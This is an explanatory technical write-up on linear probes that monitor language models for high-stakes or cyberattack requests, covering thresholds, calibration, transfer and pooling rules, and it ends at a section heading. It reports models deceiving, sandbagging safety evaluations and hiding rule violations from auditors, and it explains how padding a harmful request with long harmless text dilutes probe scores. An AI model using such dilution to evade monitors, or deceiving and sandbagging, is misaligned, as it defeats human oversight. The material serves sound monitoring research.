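To calculate detection at a 1% false positive rate, a researcher sets the threshold using the labelled low-stakes texts in the test set. A developer who has only synthetic examples must use those to set the threshold, which may not give the same false positive rate on real inputs. Suppose 1% of low-stakes synthetic messages score above 0.60, so the developer puts the threshold there. If low-stakes hospital letters generally score a little higher, 8% of them might exceed 0.60, and staff would receive eight times as many false alarms as planned.

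Kramár and colleagues tested this problem on cyberattack requests to Gemini. They set each probe's threshold on validation data, then applied it unchanged to test data of a different kind. For ordinary short traffic, the validation set contained no coding requests and the test set contained only coding requests. The thresholds still worked fairly well, with false positive rates below 2% for every probe. On very long inputs, some thresholds failed completely. One probe's false positive rate rose from 1.12% on short traffic to 82.14% on long traffic, where it caught every attack only because it flagged nearly everything.

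A threshold that still works after one distribution shift can therefore fail after another, and a developer cannot tell which will happen without some examples of the new text.

The choice also depends on how the developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues initially counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 50 times as bad as a missed attack, but found that the probes missed too many attacks and lowered the ratio to 10. For the design they eventually selected, this change raised the false alarm rate on short traffic from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%.

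### Calibration

If a probe is well calibrated, its scores can be read as probabilities, so about 30 out of every 100 texts that score near 0.3 are high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues compared the scores of their three best probe designs with GPT-4o's ratings and found that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. In their LessWrong summary, they call the calibration poor and the underestimation consistent.

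Calibration was worst on Mental Health and MTS Dialog. The MTS Dialog result may be mostly noise, since dividing 86 conversations into score ranges leaves only a few in each. But Mental Health has several hundred examples, and the probes also had low AUROC there. McKenzie and colleagues think the probes had not properly learned what counts as high-stakes in those posts. Most of the classifiers made by prompting or fine-tuning a whole language model were also poorly calibrated.

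These findings apply to test sets in which half the texts are high-stakes. In real traffic, the probe's scores could be too high instead of too low. Suppose 90% of the texts scoring 0.7 in a balanced set are high-stakes, so the score is too low. High-stakes texts are then nine times as likely as low-stakes ones to receive that score. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the odds that a conversation scoring 0.7 is high-stakes are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. This is a probability of about 8%, so the same score is now much too high.

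Poor calibration also affects systems that send a probe's uncertain cases to a language model. Because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the point of greatest uncertainty, McKenzie and colleagues chose to send the texts closest to the median score. This makes sense when half the texts are high-stakes, since the median should fall near the boundary between the two groups. When 99% of conversations are harmless, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, and the uncertain cases have much higher scores. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend the median rule for a deployed system.

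### Whether the probe has only learned GPT-4o's opinion

GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training messages and also labelled the test sets, so a probe could score well by matching GPT-4o's labels even where they are wrong. The high ceiling that Checkervarty found shows that these labels are consistent enough for a probe to learn, but it doesn't rule out this problem, because a probe could learn consistent mistakes just as easily.

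McKenzie and colleagues respond to the objection by comparing GPT-4o with human annotators. The paper's main contributors rated 20 texts from each dataset, with two people rating each text. When the researchers converted the ratings into high-stakes and low-stakes labels, the annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of texts and with each other on 77.6%. On the 10-point scale, an annotator's rating differed from GPT-4o's by 1.57 points on average and from the other annotator's by 1.69.

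The annotators agreed more with GPT-4o than with each other, as we would expect if GPT-4o's labels were right and the annotators made independent mistakes. Each annotator would then be right 86.7% of the time. Two of them would both be right on about 75% of texts and both wrong on about 2%, so they would agree on about 77%, almost exactly the observed figure.

If the annotators instead shared a view of "high-stakes" that differed from GPT-4o's, they would agree with each other more often. If they all differed from GPT-4o on the same one text in ten, they would have to agree with each other about 92% of the time to produce the same 86.7% agreement with GPT-4o. The data make a difference that large unlikely. If they shared a difference on one text in twenty, they would agree with each other about 83% of the time, which is harder to rule out with so few texts.

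The reply is therefore fairly convincing on whether GPT-4o's labels match the researchers' own understanding, but it leaves several things open:

- **Who the annotators were.** The people checking the labels had designed the study and worked with GPT-4o's ratings throughout. Doctors or content moderators might draw the line elsewhere.
- **Which texts they checked.** The annotators rated texts from the finished datasets, after the removal of those that GPT-4o found ambiguous. Their agreement with GPT-4o would probably be lower on the original samples.
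- **How agreement varies.** On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require cultural background knowledge, the annotators agreed with each other on 58% of texts and with GPT-4o on 75%. Some of the probe's apparent errors there may be errors in the labels.
- **How the probe compares with people.** McKenzie and colleagues do not report the probe's accuracy against the human ratings. This would be the most direct test of whether it shares GPT-4o's mistakes.

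McKenzie and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's stakes ratings correlate with an independently measured dangerous behaviour, deception by Llama-3.3-70B, but the results are mixed. Higher stakes went with more deception in two groups of tests, one on lying and one on deliberate underperformance. Two other groups showed no clear relationship, and the relationship was negative in a test where the model could hide a rule violation from an auditor. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence that the labels are right, because a conversation about a drug overdose, for example, can be high-stakes without any deception.

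Other studies rely less on one model's labels. For his harmful-reply and instruction-following tests, Checkervarty kept an example only if two separate language-model judgements matched the intended label, and he checked 30–40% of the examples by hand. His high-stakes tests, however, reuse the GPT-4o labels. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label their short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them. Expert labelling is easier for cyberattacks than for high-stakes conversations, which can involve medicine, law, finance or almost any other subject.

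### The missing middle cases

Removing every text rated from 4 to 7 also makes the test easier than real monitoring. A patient's question about a mild but persistent side effect, or an employee's question about whether to report a small accounting error, might well be rated 5 or 6. The test sets contain few such cases, so the probe mostly has to separate clearly serious texts from trivial ones. Including the middle cases, with a dividing line at 5, would probably lower the AUROC, because many more pairs of texts would be similar in seriousness.

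The estimate of 9,900 false alarms in a million conversations is calculated as if every conversation were either clearly high-stakes or clearly harmless. Suppose another 50,000 are moderately serious and the probe flags 10% of them. Staff would then have 5,000 more alarms to review, which is more than the 4,300 high-stakes conversations caught. Whether those alarms are mistakes depends on what the operator wants to find, and the published error rates do not include them.

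## Why a pre-trained model's activations may carry a concept to new text

A probe trained only on short messages written by GPT-4o reaches an average AUROC of 0.916 on medical reports, chatbot conversations and other texts that look quite different from those messages. The usual explanation is that the language model already learned much of what danger looks like in pre-training, by predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text, so the probe doesn't have to learn it all from 8,000 messages.

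A language model's pre-training text includes novels, forum posts, legal documents and medical articles. The words that follow "the patient stopped breathing" or "my dad won't wake up" are easier to predict if the model's activations encode that someone is in danger. Pre-training therefore favours activations that encode properties of text, called features, that recur across styles. If the danger feature lies roughly along one direction in the space of activations, a probe can learn that direction from a modest number of labelled examples. Training the probe doesn't alter the language model, so the feature should still indicate danger in kinds of text that the examples didn't cover.

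Any of these steps can fail. The model may represent danger differently in a clinical note than in a chat message, representing the concept may take several directions, or the probe may learn a different direction that happens to separate the training examples equally well.

There is some evidence that models learn useful features early in pre-training. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of theory about large language models, reports that concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable at that stage, which means a linear probe can tell positive examples from negative ones.

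### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made it precise using pairs of words. A language model stores a vector for every word it can output. If the difference between male and female is a direction, then the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" should point the same way as "woman" minus "man".

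One test of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters covered 27 concepts, including verb tense, plurals and translation between languages. For 26 of them, the differences between matched words lined up far better than those between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

Park and colleagues also proved that, if such a direction exists, the log-odds that the next word is "queen" rather than "king" are a linear function of the activation, the same form as a linear probe's score before the sigmoid. In one experiment, they computed a French–Spanish direction from pairs of translated words and used it to score passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. Although it came from isolated words, this direction separated the passages by language, which the male–female direction did not do.

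This is a simple case of transfer, but language is much easier to define than stakes. Changing "king" to "roi" changes little besides the language, whereas no single word turns a low-stakes situation into a high-stakes one. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. The 2023 results also cover only the vectors from which the model directly predicts words, not intermediate layers such as layer 31 of 80, which McKenzie and colleagues probed.

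Matched pairs help explain how a few examples can locate a direction. The difference between the activations of a high-stakes message and its low-stakes partner reflects the stakes, but also the topic and phrasing. Averaging over 100 independent pairs reduces the random differences to about a tenth of their size in one pair, but differences that recur in every pair remain. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, which could lead a probe for French to also detect text about men. Similarly, if the high-stakes messages consistently sound more alarming, the direction will also reflect how alarming a message sounds.

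### What happens when the style changes

A new style doesn't change a probe's weighted sum if it moves activations at right angles to the probe's weight vector. In the toy example with weights (2, −1), clinical style moved every activation by (−0.6, +0.7), which lowered the sum by 1.9. A shift of (0.5, 1.0) would have left the sum unchanged, because 2 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.

Using a measure of angle they designed for the purpose, Park and colleagues found that most pairs of unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, disputes the finding's significance, arguing that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. This makes the probe less sensitive to random shifts in the activations, but the difference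 between GPT-4o's messages and hospital reports is not random, and the probe's weights may depend on features of GPT-4o's style.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests how ordinary context affects activations for days of the week. It uses 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, and replaces that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations by the same vector, so the differences between the days survived. However, a monitor compares texts with different contexts, and each context adds its own shift. Unless those shifts are perpendicular to the probe's weights, they can change which text scores higher.

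### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some features cannot be represented along a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Experiments in the paper on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

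A linear probe can still use part of such a feature. A straight line in the plane can separate neighbouring days, such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the other five. Whether a linear probe works therefore depends on how the positive examples are arranged, even when the activations contain all the information it needs.

High-stakes situations include overdoses, frauds and chemical leaks, which might each have a separate direction. To test this, Checkervarty took each kind of conversation and subtracted the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. The resulting directions were nearly perpendicular, for high-stakes situations as much as for instruction-following. Yet on synthetic text, the direction from one kind of high-stakes conversation ranked the examples of another with an AUROC of 0.95.

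A probe can transfer between two domains even when their high-stakes directions are nearly perpendicular. As a toy example, suppose the activations have three coordinates, for illness, money and danger. High-stakes medical messages differ from low-stakes ones by (3, 0, 1), and high-stakes financial messages differ by (0, 3, 1). The angle between these directions is about 84 degrees, but the medical direction gives high-stakes financial messages a higher score than low-stakes ones because their danger coordinate is higher. If little else varies along the medical direction, this small difference is enough to rank nearly every financial message correctly.

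In natural text, other features also vary, and the same simple directions transferred between kinds of high-stakes conversation with an AUROC of only 0.62. Fully trained probes reached 0.87, probably because training can reduce the weight on features that vary for unrelated reasons. The shared part therefore seems to exist in natural text too, but averaging alone does not isolate it well.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A monitor needs only a weak version, in which some linear probe separates positives from negatives on both the training examples and the new text, even if the concept is not a single direction. Training must also find that probe.

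### What learning theory guarantees

Ben-David and colleagues proved a general limit on how badly a classifier can transfer in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to any classifier h chosen from a fixed set, such as all linear probes on one layer:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

For the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, the source is the synthetic messages and the target is the natural text:

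- **Source error** is the share of synthetic messages the probe gets wrong. A developer can measure it on messages held back from training.
- **The divergence d** describes how differently linear probes behave on the two collections. Take any two probes and measure how often they disagree on synthetic messages and on natural texts. Half of d is the largest gap between these two rates, over all possible pairs of probes.
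- **The joint error λ** is the error of the best single probe for both collections, adding its error on the synthetic messages to its error on the natural text. Measuring it requires labelled natural examples.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint probe. When h is wrong on a natural text, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on natural text exceeds their rate on synthetic messages by at most ½ d. On synthetic messages, they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

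If the source error is 1%, half the divergence is 4% and the joint error is 6%, then the probe is wrong on at most 11% of natural texts. If half the divergence is 95% and the other two values stay the same, the limit is 102%, which gives no guarantee.

The second case is probably the realistic one. If one linear classifier flags every medical report and no synthetic message, and another flags nothing, the two disagree on every report and on no synthetic message, so half the divergence is 100%. A classifier close to the first almost certainly exists, because the medical reports are about eight times as long as the synthetic messages and use different vocabulary.

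The bound therefore permits complete failure without predicting it, because it covers the worst case, including pairs of classifiers that have nothing to do with stakes. A probe can transfer well despite a large divergence if it relies on features that work in both collections.

The bound is more useful for identifying what went wrong. Suppose one probe detects the word "emergency" and another detects actual danger, and they agree on every synthetic message but disagree on half of the natural texts. Both have zero source error, and the joint error can also be zero because the second probe works everywhere. The first probe's failure comes entirely from the divergence. More synthetic messages of the same type would not help identify the better probe, because both probes label them correctly. If identical text needs different labels in the two settings, as with the request for a stock price,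 the joint error is high instead.

### Fixed features and fine-tuning

A probe's small number of parameters is a weaker reason to expect good transfer than is often assumed. A linear classifier with 8,193 parameters can fit almost any labelling of 8,000 messages, including a random one. The probe's high AUROC on held-back synthetic messages shows that it has not simply memorised its examples, but it may still have learned regularities that exist only in GPT-4o's writing.

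The stronger argument is that probing preserves the pre-trained features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared probing with fine-tuning in image recognition, averaging results over ten pairs of image collections, such as photographs of the same objects from different sources. Fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on new images from the training collection (85% compared with 83%), but less accurate on images from the other collection (59% compared with 66%).

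One explanation is that fine-tuning changes a feature only for the kinds of input that appear in the training data. Suppose x₁ measures danger described in everyday words and x₂ measures danger described in clinical terms. Pre-training has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is twice that sum. The training examples contain only everyday language, so x₂ is zero in all of them.

A probe leaves the feature unchanged and learns to multiply it by 2, which is also correct for clinical text. Fine-tuning changes both the multiplier and the feature. If it starts from a multiplier of zero and takes very small steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The weight on x₂ stays the same because no training example involves x₂. The product is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on all the training examples but too low for clinical danger.

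Kumar and colleagues proved their result for simple linear networks, where stopping training early does not solve the problem. In real image networks, they found that fine-tuning changed the features of images like the training data more than those of unfamiliar images, as their result predicts. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning from there mostly avoided the damage. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy by 10 points on unfamiliar images and 1 point on familiar ones.

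However, fine-tuning did better than probing on unfamiliar images when the pre-trained features were weaker or the two collections were very similar.

McKenzie and colleagues provide a test with language models, with mixed results. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B transferred better than a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. But a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe, although both were trained on the same synthetic messages.

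The Gemma result may be due more to training settings than to distorted features. McKenzie and colleagues suspect they did not tune Gemma well enough. Changing the number of batches combined before each update raised Gemma's AUROC on the ToolACE development data from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Fine-tuning results also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

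The comparison is also uneven, since the probe used the activations of a much larger model. A fairer comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B for both methods. The probe on that model has an average AUROC of 0.887, so fine-tuning worked better, despite the large distribution shift.

One possible reason is that a probe can use only the features from one intermediate layer, while fine-tuning can improve how the model combines information across a conversation. The 8-billion-parameter model's features may also be too weak for a probe to outperform fine-tuning. In either case, keeping the features fixed does not guarantee better transfer. Probes needed fewer examples than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so they may be better when training data are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned with a new classification layer rather than starting from a trained probe, so their results do not show whether the two-step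 method would help here.

### What the probe gains from the activations

To check that the probe uses more than vocabulary, McKenzie and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the same synthetic messages to identify high-stakes texts from how often each word appears. The classifier gives more weight to words that appear in few texts. It was the best of several simple designs they tried, but did far worse than the probe on the natural datasets.

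The result rules out the possibility that the probe merely counts the same words, but it does not show that the probe responds to the situation each message describes. If "cardiac arrest" never appears in the synthetic messages, the word-statistics classifier cannot score it. A language model's activations can place it close to "heart attack", so a probe that detects alarming vocabulary could flag it too. Such a probe would transfer much better than a word count but still make mistakes on messages about emergency exits. The 39% of training messages in Hindi, German or French also give the word-statistics classifier little help with English, whereas a language model may represent the same danger similarly in all four languages.

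If pre-training supplies the useful features, better models should produce better probes. McKenzie and colleagues found a modest improvement with size:

| Model | Average AUROC of the probe | Ordering errors per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 113 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 84 |

Most of the gain comes between 8 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma and Llama differ in training data and design, so comparing these three models cannot isolate the effect of size. Still, the small improvement from 27 to 70 billion suggests that a larger model alone will not remove the remaining errors. For harder concepts, probes can fail completely on small models. For example, Checkervarty's synthetic examples produced no useful instruction-following probe on Llama-3.2-1B.

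The AUROC of a probe trained on the natural datasets themselves is a ceiling that helps show where the remaining errors come from. Besides the 0.981 for high-stakes situations, Checkervarty found ceilings of at least 0.984 for harmful replies and 0.980 for instruction-following. By contrast, a probe trained on 590 synthetic examples written from a general description of instruction-following averaged only 0.71. A linear probe can separate the natural examples almost perfectly, but training on these synthetic examples does not produce the right weights.

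However, a high ceiling shows only that a dataset's labels are easy to predict from the activations. A probe trained on that dataset can use its shortcuts as well as the concept. In one of the instruction-following tests, every negative reply is a refusal written from a template, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising phrases such as "I can't help with that".

### Deception, truth and instruction-following

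Transfer varies widely between concepts. Some of the best results come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, who also used Llama-3.3-70B. They tried two sets of training examples, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisting of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes could detect more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

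The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, while the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes texts. The difference is partly due to how the two groups measured false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold on chat unrelated to deception, which is easier to tell apart from deceptive responses than a routine medical report is from an urgent one. Their probe also sometimes reacted to text about deception when the model had no intention to deceive.

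The evidence on truth is more mixed. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, Wagner (2024) trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods, ten layers and 18 datasets. The questions ranged from which country a city is in to whether a news article is about business or sport. He tested each probe on the other datasets and divided its accuracy on each one by that of the best probe trained on that dataset.

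Among probes on the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the directly trained probe's accuracy, and the best recovered 92.8% on average. These percentages make transfer look better than it is, because random guessing also recovers some accuracy. If the directly trained probe is right 95% of the time on a two-way question, guessing recovers 53% of that accuracy, and a probe that recovers 80% is right 76% of the time.

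The best probe used one of the simplest methods, which takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. A related method that also adjusts for how the activations vary within the training set did better on that set but worse on the others. This resembles the trade-off in image recognition, where fitting the training data more closely made transfer worse.

Other truth probes have failed more clearly. McKenzie and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who showed that probes built by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) failed simple tests of generalisation. This is consistent with Wagner's findings, since most of his probes also fell short of 80%. His best probes show that transfer is possible, but someone with only one training set cannot easily tell whether their own probe would do as well.

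Instruction-following transfers worst. Checkervarty cites Heo and colleagues (2025), who found a direction for instruction-following that did not transfer between types of instruction. He also found weak transfer when he trained a probe on real examples of one way of following or failing to follow instructions and tested it on the others. The typical AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.87 for high-stakes situations.

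The refusal examples suggest one reason. A probe trained on them did little better than chance on every other type of instruction-following failure, such as contradicting a document the user supplied. A probe can classify the training examples correctly just by recognising refusals, but that doesn't help it tell whether an answer matches a document. Judging whether a reply followed the instruction can require quite different information from one case to the next, even though a person would see it as the same question.

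### A concept and its correlates

Successful transfer rules out shortcuts that exist only in the training data, but not those that also work in the test data. If 93% of high-stakes natural texts and 10% of low-stakes ones mentioned illness, crime or death, a probe that detected only these mentions would have an AUROC of 0.915, almost exactly the average that McKenzie and colleagues report. Testing on more datasets would not reveal this shortcut if serious situations involve the same subjects in all of them.

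To separate a concept from a correlate, researchers need examples that have one without the other. An obvious correlate of truth is how likely a statement is to appear in ordinary text. Wagner therefore used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose false answers sound plausible, and found that 94.6% of the probes that had transferred well measured something more than likelihood. Negated statements, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", can also help separate the two. In a comment on Wagner's post, a researcher who had worked on some of the original datasets describes sets of negated statements in which the true ones tend to be less likely than the false ones. In one such set, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63, yet truth probes often still worked.

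An equivalent test for stakes would pair calm descriptions of serious danger with alarmed descriptions of trivial problems, across many subjects. The difficult messages that McKenzie and colleagues wrote by hand include some such cases, but they are not a systematic test.

An operator can rely on a probe that detects a correlate of a concept as long as the correlate keeps appearing with the concept. For example, a probe that detects danger from alarmed language may work reasonably well when frightened people write to a chatbot, but it works poorly on hospital records, where a doctor may report a life-threatening result in the same flat tone as a normal one.

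## Scoring inputs longer than the training examples

How well a probe handles long inputs depends heavily on its pooling rule, which combines the token scores into one score for the whole text. A rule that works on short messages can fail almost completely on a prompt that contains several software projects.

### Six pooling rules

For a text of n tokens, let s(t) = w · a(t) + b be the score of token t before the sigmoid. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling these scores and applied the sigmoid to the pooled score.

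| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | Σ s(t) / n |
| Last token | s(n) |
| Maximum | max over t of s(t) |
| Maximum of rolling means | max over i of [s(i) + … + s(i + T − 1)] / T |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ e^(s(t)/φ) s(t) / Σ e^(s(t)/φ) |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ e^(q · a(t)) (v · a(t)) / Σ e^(q · a(t)) |

The rolling mean averages the scores in each window of T consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. The softmax-weighted mean gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The constant φ, called the temperature, controls how much more. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and a very low one gives the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5.

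The attention-weighted mean has two learned vectors instead of one. The query vector q determines how much a token counts, and the value vector v determines whether it raises or lowers the score. A word can therefore count heavily without raising the score. In one text that McKenzie and colleagues analysed, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", which had low values, so it classified the text as low-stakes.

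Each training label applies to a whole text, so training adjusts the vectors until the pooled scores fit the labels. If pooling takes the mean, a single harmless token can score very high with little effect on the training loss, as long as the other tokens bring the average down. If the developer later switches to taking the highest score, that token can make a harmless text score very high.

### Dilution and stray scores

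Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a text describe something dangerous and score 8 each, while every other token scores −1. In a 50-token text, the mean is (10 × 8 − 40) / 50 = 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.69. In a 1,000-token text, the mean is (10 × 8 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91, which becomes 0.29. The dangerous passage is the same, but the additional harmless tokens lower the mean. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would miss the passage in any text longer than 90 tokens.

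The other rules dilute the passage at different rates:

| Rule | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | −0.91 | −1.00 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | 4.42 | −0.48 | −1.00 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 1 | 8.00 | 7.89 | −0.26 |
| Maximum of 40-token means | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Maximum | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

At a temperature of 1, each dangerous token has about 8,100 times the weight of a harmless one. Ten dangerous tokens therefore outweigh the rest of a 1,000-token text, but not 900,000 harmless tokens. An attention-weighted mean has the same weakness unless training makes the difference in weights larger. The last-token rule is not in the table because its score depends on where the passage falls and how much of it the final activation still reflects.

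Using the maximum token score avoids dilution but produces more false alarms as texts get longer. Suppose each token in a harmless text has a 0.1% chance of a stray score high enough to trigger an alarm. The chance of at least one such score is about 5% in a 50-token text (1 − 0.999^50), 55% in an 800-token text, and practically 100% in a 900,000-token text. To flag only 1% of harmless texts that long, the rate of stray scores would have to be about one token in 90 million. This calculation treats tokens as independent. Stray scores in real text probably cluster, which would make false alarms somewhat rarer, but the risk would still grow with length.

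Averaging over a window protects against stray scores. If one harmless token scores 8 and its neighbours score −1, the average over 40 tokens is −0.78. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also averages scores over consecutive tokens for this reason, since a single stray activation could otherwise flag a whole reply. But the window length has to suit the length of the passage the probe needs to detect. A 40-token window reduces the ten-token passage's score from 8 to 1.25, and would reduce a two-token passage's score to −0.55.

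### Texts of up to about 800 tokens

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on six external datasets with average lengths from 23 to 804 tokens. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences among them. The last-token probe did consistently badly. The two maximum rules also did worse overall, but nearly matched the best three on the doctor–patient conversations in MTS Dialog.

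McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from every token, and only the three best rules use all the tokens. The maximum rules may have done well on MTS Dialog because a few specific words are enough to judge the stakes there, but this is a guess, since that test set has only 86 conversations.

The results for the mean suggest that evidence of high stakes is usually spread through a medical report. If most high-stakes reports had only ten tokens among 800 that indicated high stakes, the mean would have had trouble separating them from routine reports. A report on a heart attack probably mentions it repeatedly. The language model also spreads the evidence, since even a sentence about visiting hours can have a different activation after a cardiac arrest than after a routine check-up.

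Dilution still occurs when a text combines two subjects. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people on the streets. They found that combining a high-stakes request with harmless material like this can lower the attention probe's score.

The last-token probe is weak even though the final activation can draw on the entire text, because the model computes that activation to predict the next token, not to summarise what came before. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the earlier context in any single activation as compressed and filtered, so that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. Scores from a single position can also be unstable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which tracks probe scores while a model reasons, the last-token score moved by an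 average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a 0-to-1 scale, while scores based on a running average or maximum were much steadier.

The best rule also depends on how much training data the developer has. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe did best with small training sets, while the attention and softmax probes needed more examples to reach their best results.

### Prompts of about 900,000 tokens

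Kramár and colleagues tested a far larger change in length. Their probes use activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the model's input. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long: 1,928 short attack prompts curated by cybersecurity experts, 1,206 short harmless prompts that included real user traffic, and 41 synthetic multi-turn attacks. The short prompts each had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

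The ordinary test traffic came from a different Google product than the training traffic, and the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make these prompts, the researchers started with a short request, had Gemini name related software projects on GitHub, and filled the rest of the prompt with the projects' code. In the harmful versions, the attack request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last project. A 50-token request would make up one in every 18,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt.

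The researchers compared the mean and attention rules with several designs meant for long inputs. Except in the linear probes, a small neural network with two layers of 100 units first transforms each activation. Three of the designs for long inputs work as follows:

- **Running average.** This rule, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed, trains a linear probe with the mean. At test time it computes E(t) = ½ s(t) + ½ E(t − 1) for each token and keeps the highest value.
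- **MultiMax.** The probe has several value vectors, called heads. For each head, it finds the highest-scoring token in the text, and it then adds up these maximums.
- **Rolling-means attention.** The probe computes an attention-weighted mean within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. It has ten heads by default, each with its own query and value vectors.

Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on short prompts and kept it for all the test sets. The table gives the error rates for some of the probes, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier for comparison:

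| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% | 11% |
| Linear, running average | 1.7% | 13.5% | 5% | 75% | 17% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 36% | 3% | 10% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 21% | 10% | 6% |
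| Rolling-means attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% | 7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% | 14% |

As the dilution example predicts, the mean and attention probes caught most short attacks, missing 14% and 10% respectively, but failed when nearly a million tokens of code accompanied the same kind of request. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' statement that attention weighting suffers from overtriggering on long inputs.

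The attention probe might have worked on long prompts with a lower threshold. In the earlier example, the softmax-weighted mean at a temperature of 1 is −0.26 for the dangerous 900,000-token text and would be −1 for a harmless one, so the dangerous text still scores higher. With the plain mean, the scores differ by only 0.0001, which ordinary variation between software projects would easily hide. Kramár and colleagues do not report AUROC on the long prompts, so we can't tell how well either probe still ranked attacks above harmless code.

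Stray scores are a problem for the MultiMax probe with 20 heads because it adds up 20 maximums, each of which can only stay the same or rise as a text gets longer. It flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, while the version with the default number of heads flagged 7.8%. The running average does little to smooth out stray scores because the newest token makes up half of it. If one token scores 8 after a long run of −1s, the running average jumps to 3.5, while a plain average over ten tokens would rise only to −0.1.

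Switching rules after training can also produce false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention weighting and then applied MultiMax, it flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Training had not forced down every high value, because a token with a small weight hardly affects an attention-weighted mean. But MultiMax ignores the weights and picks the highest values. After the same switch, a probe trained with rolling-means attention flagged only 1.9% of harmless long prompts and missed 1.7% of attacks. One likely reason is that its training had already kept every ten-token window in harmless text from scoring high.

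Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that resemble MultiMax. The best one keeps the maximum and minimum of each learned feature across the text. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. The final version trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long ones to score candidates, so these results do not purely reflect transfer from short to long prompts.

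### Training on long prompts

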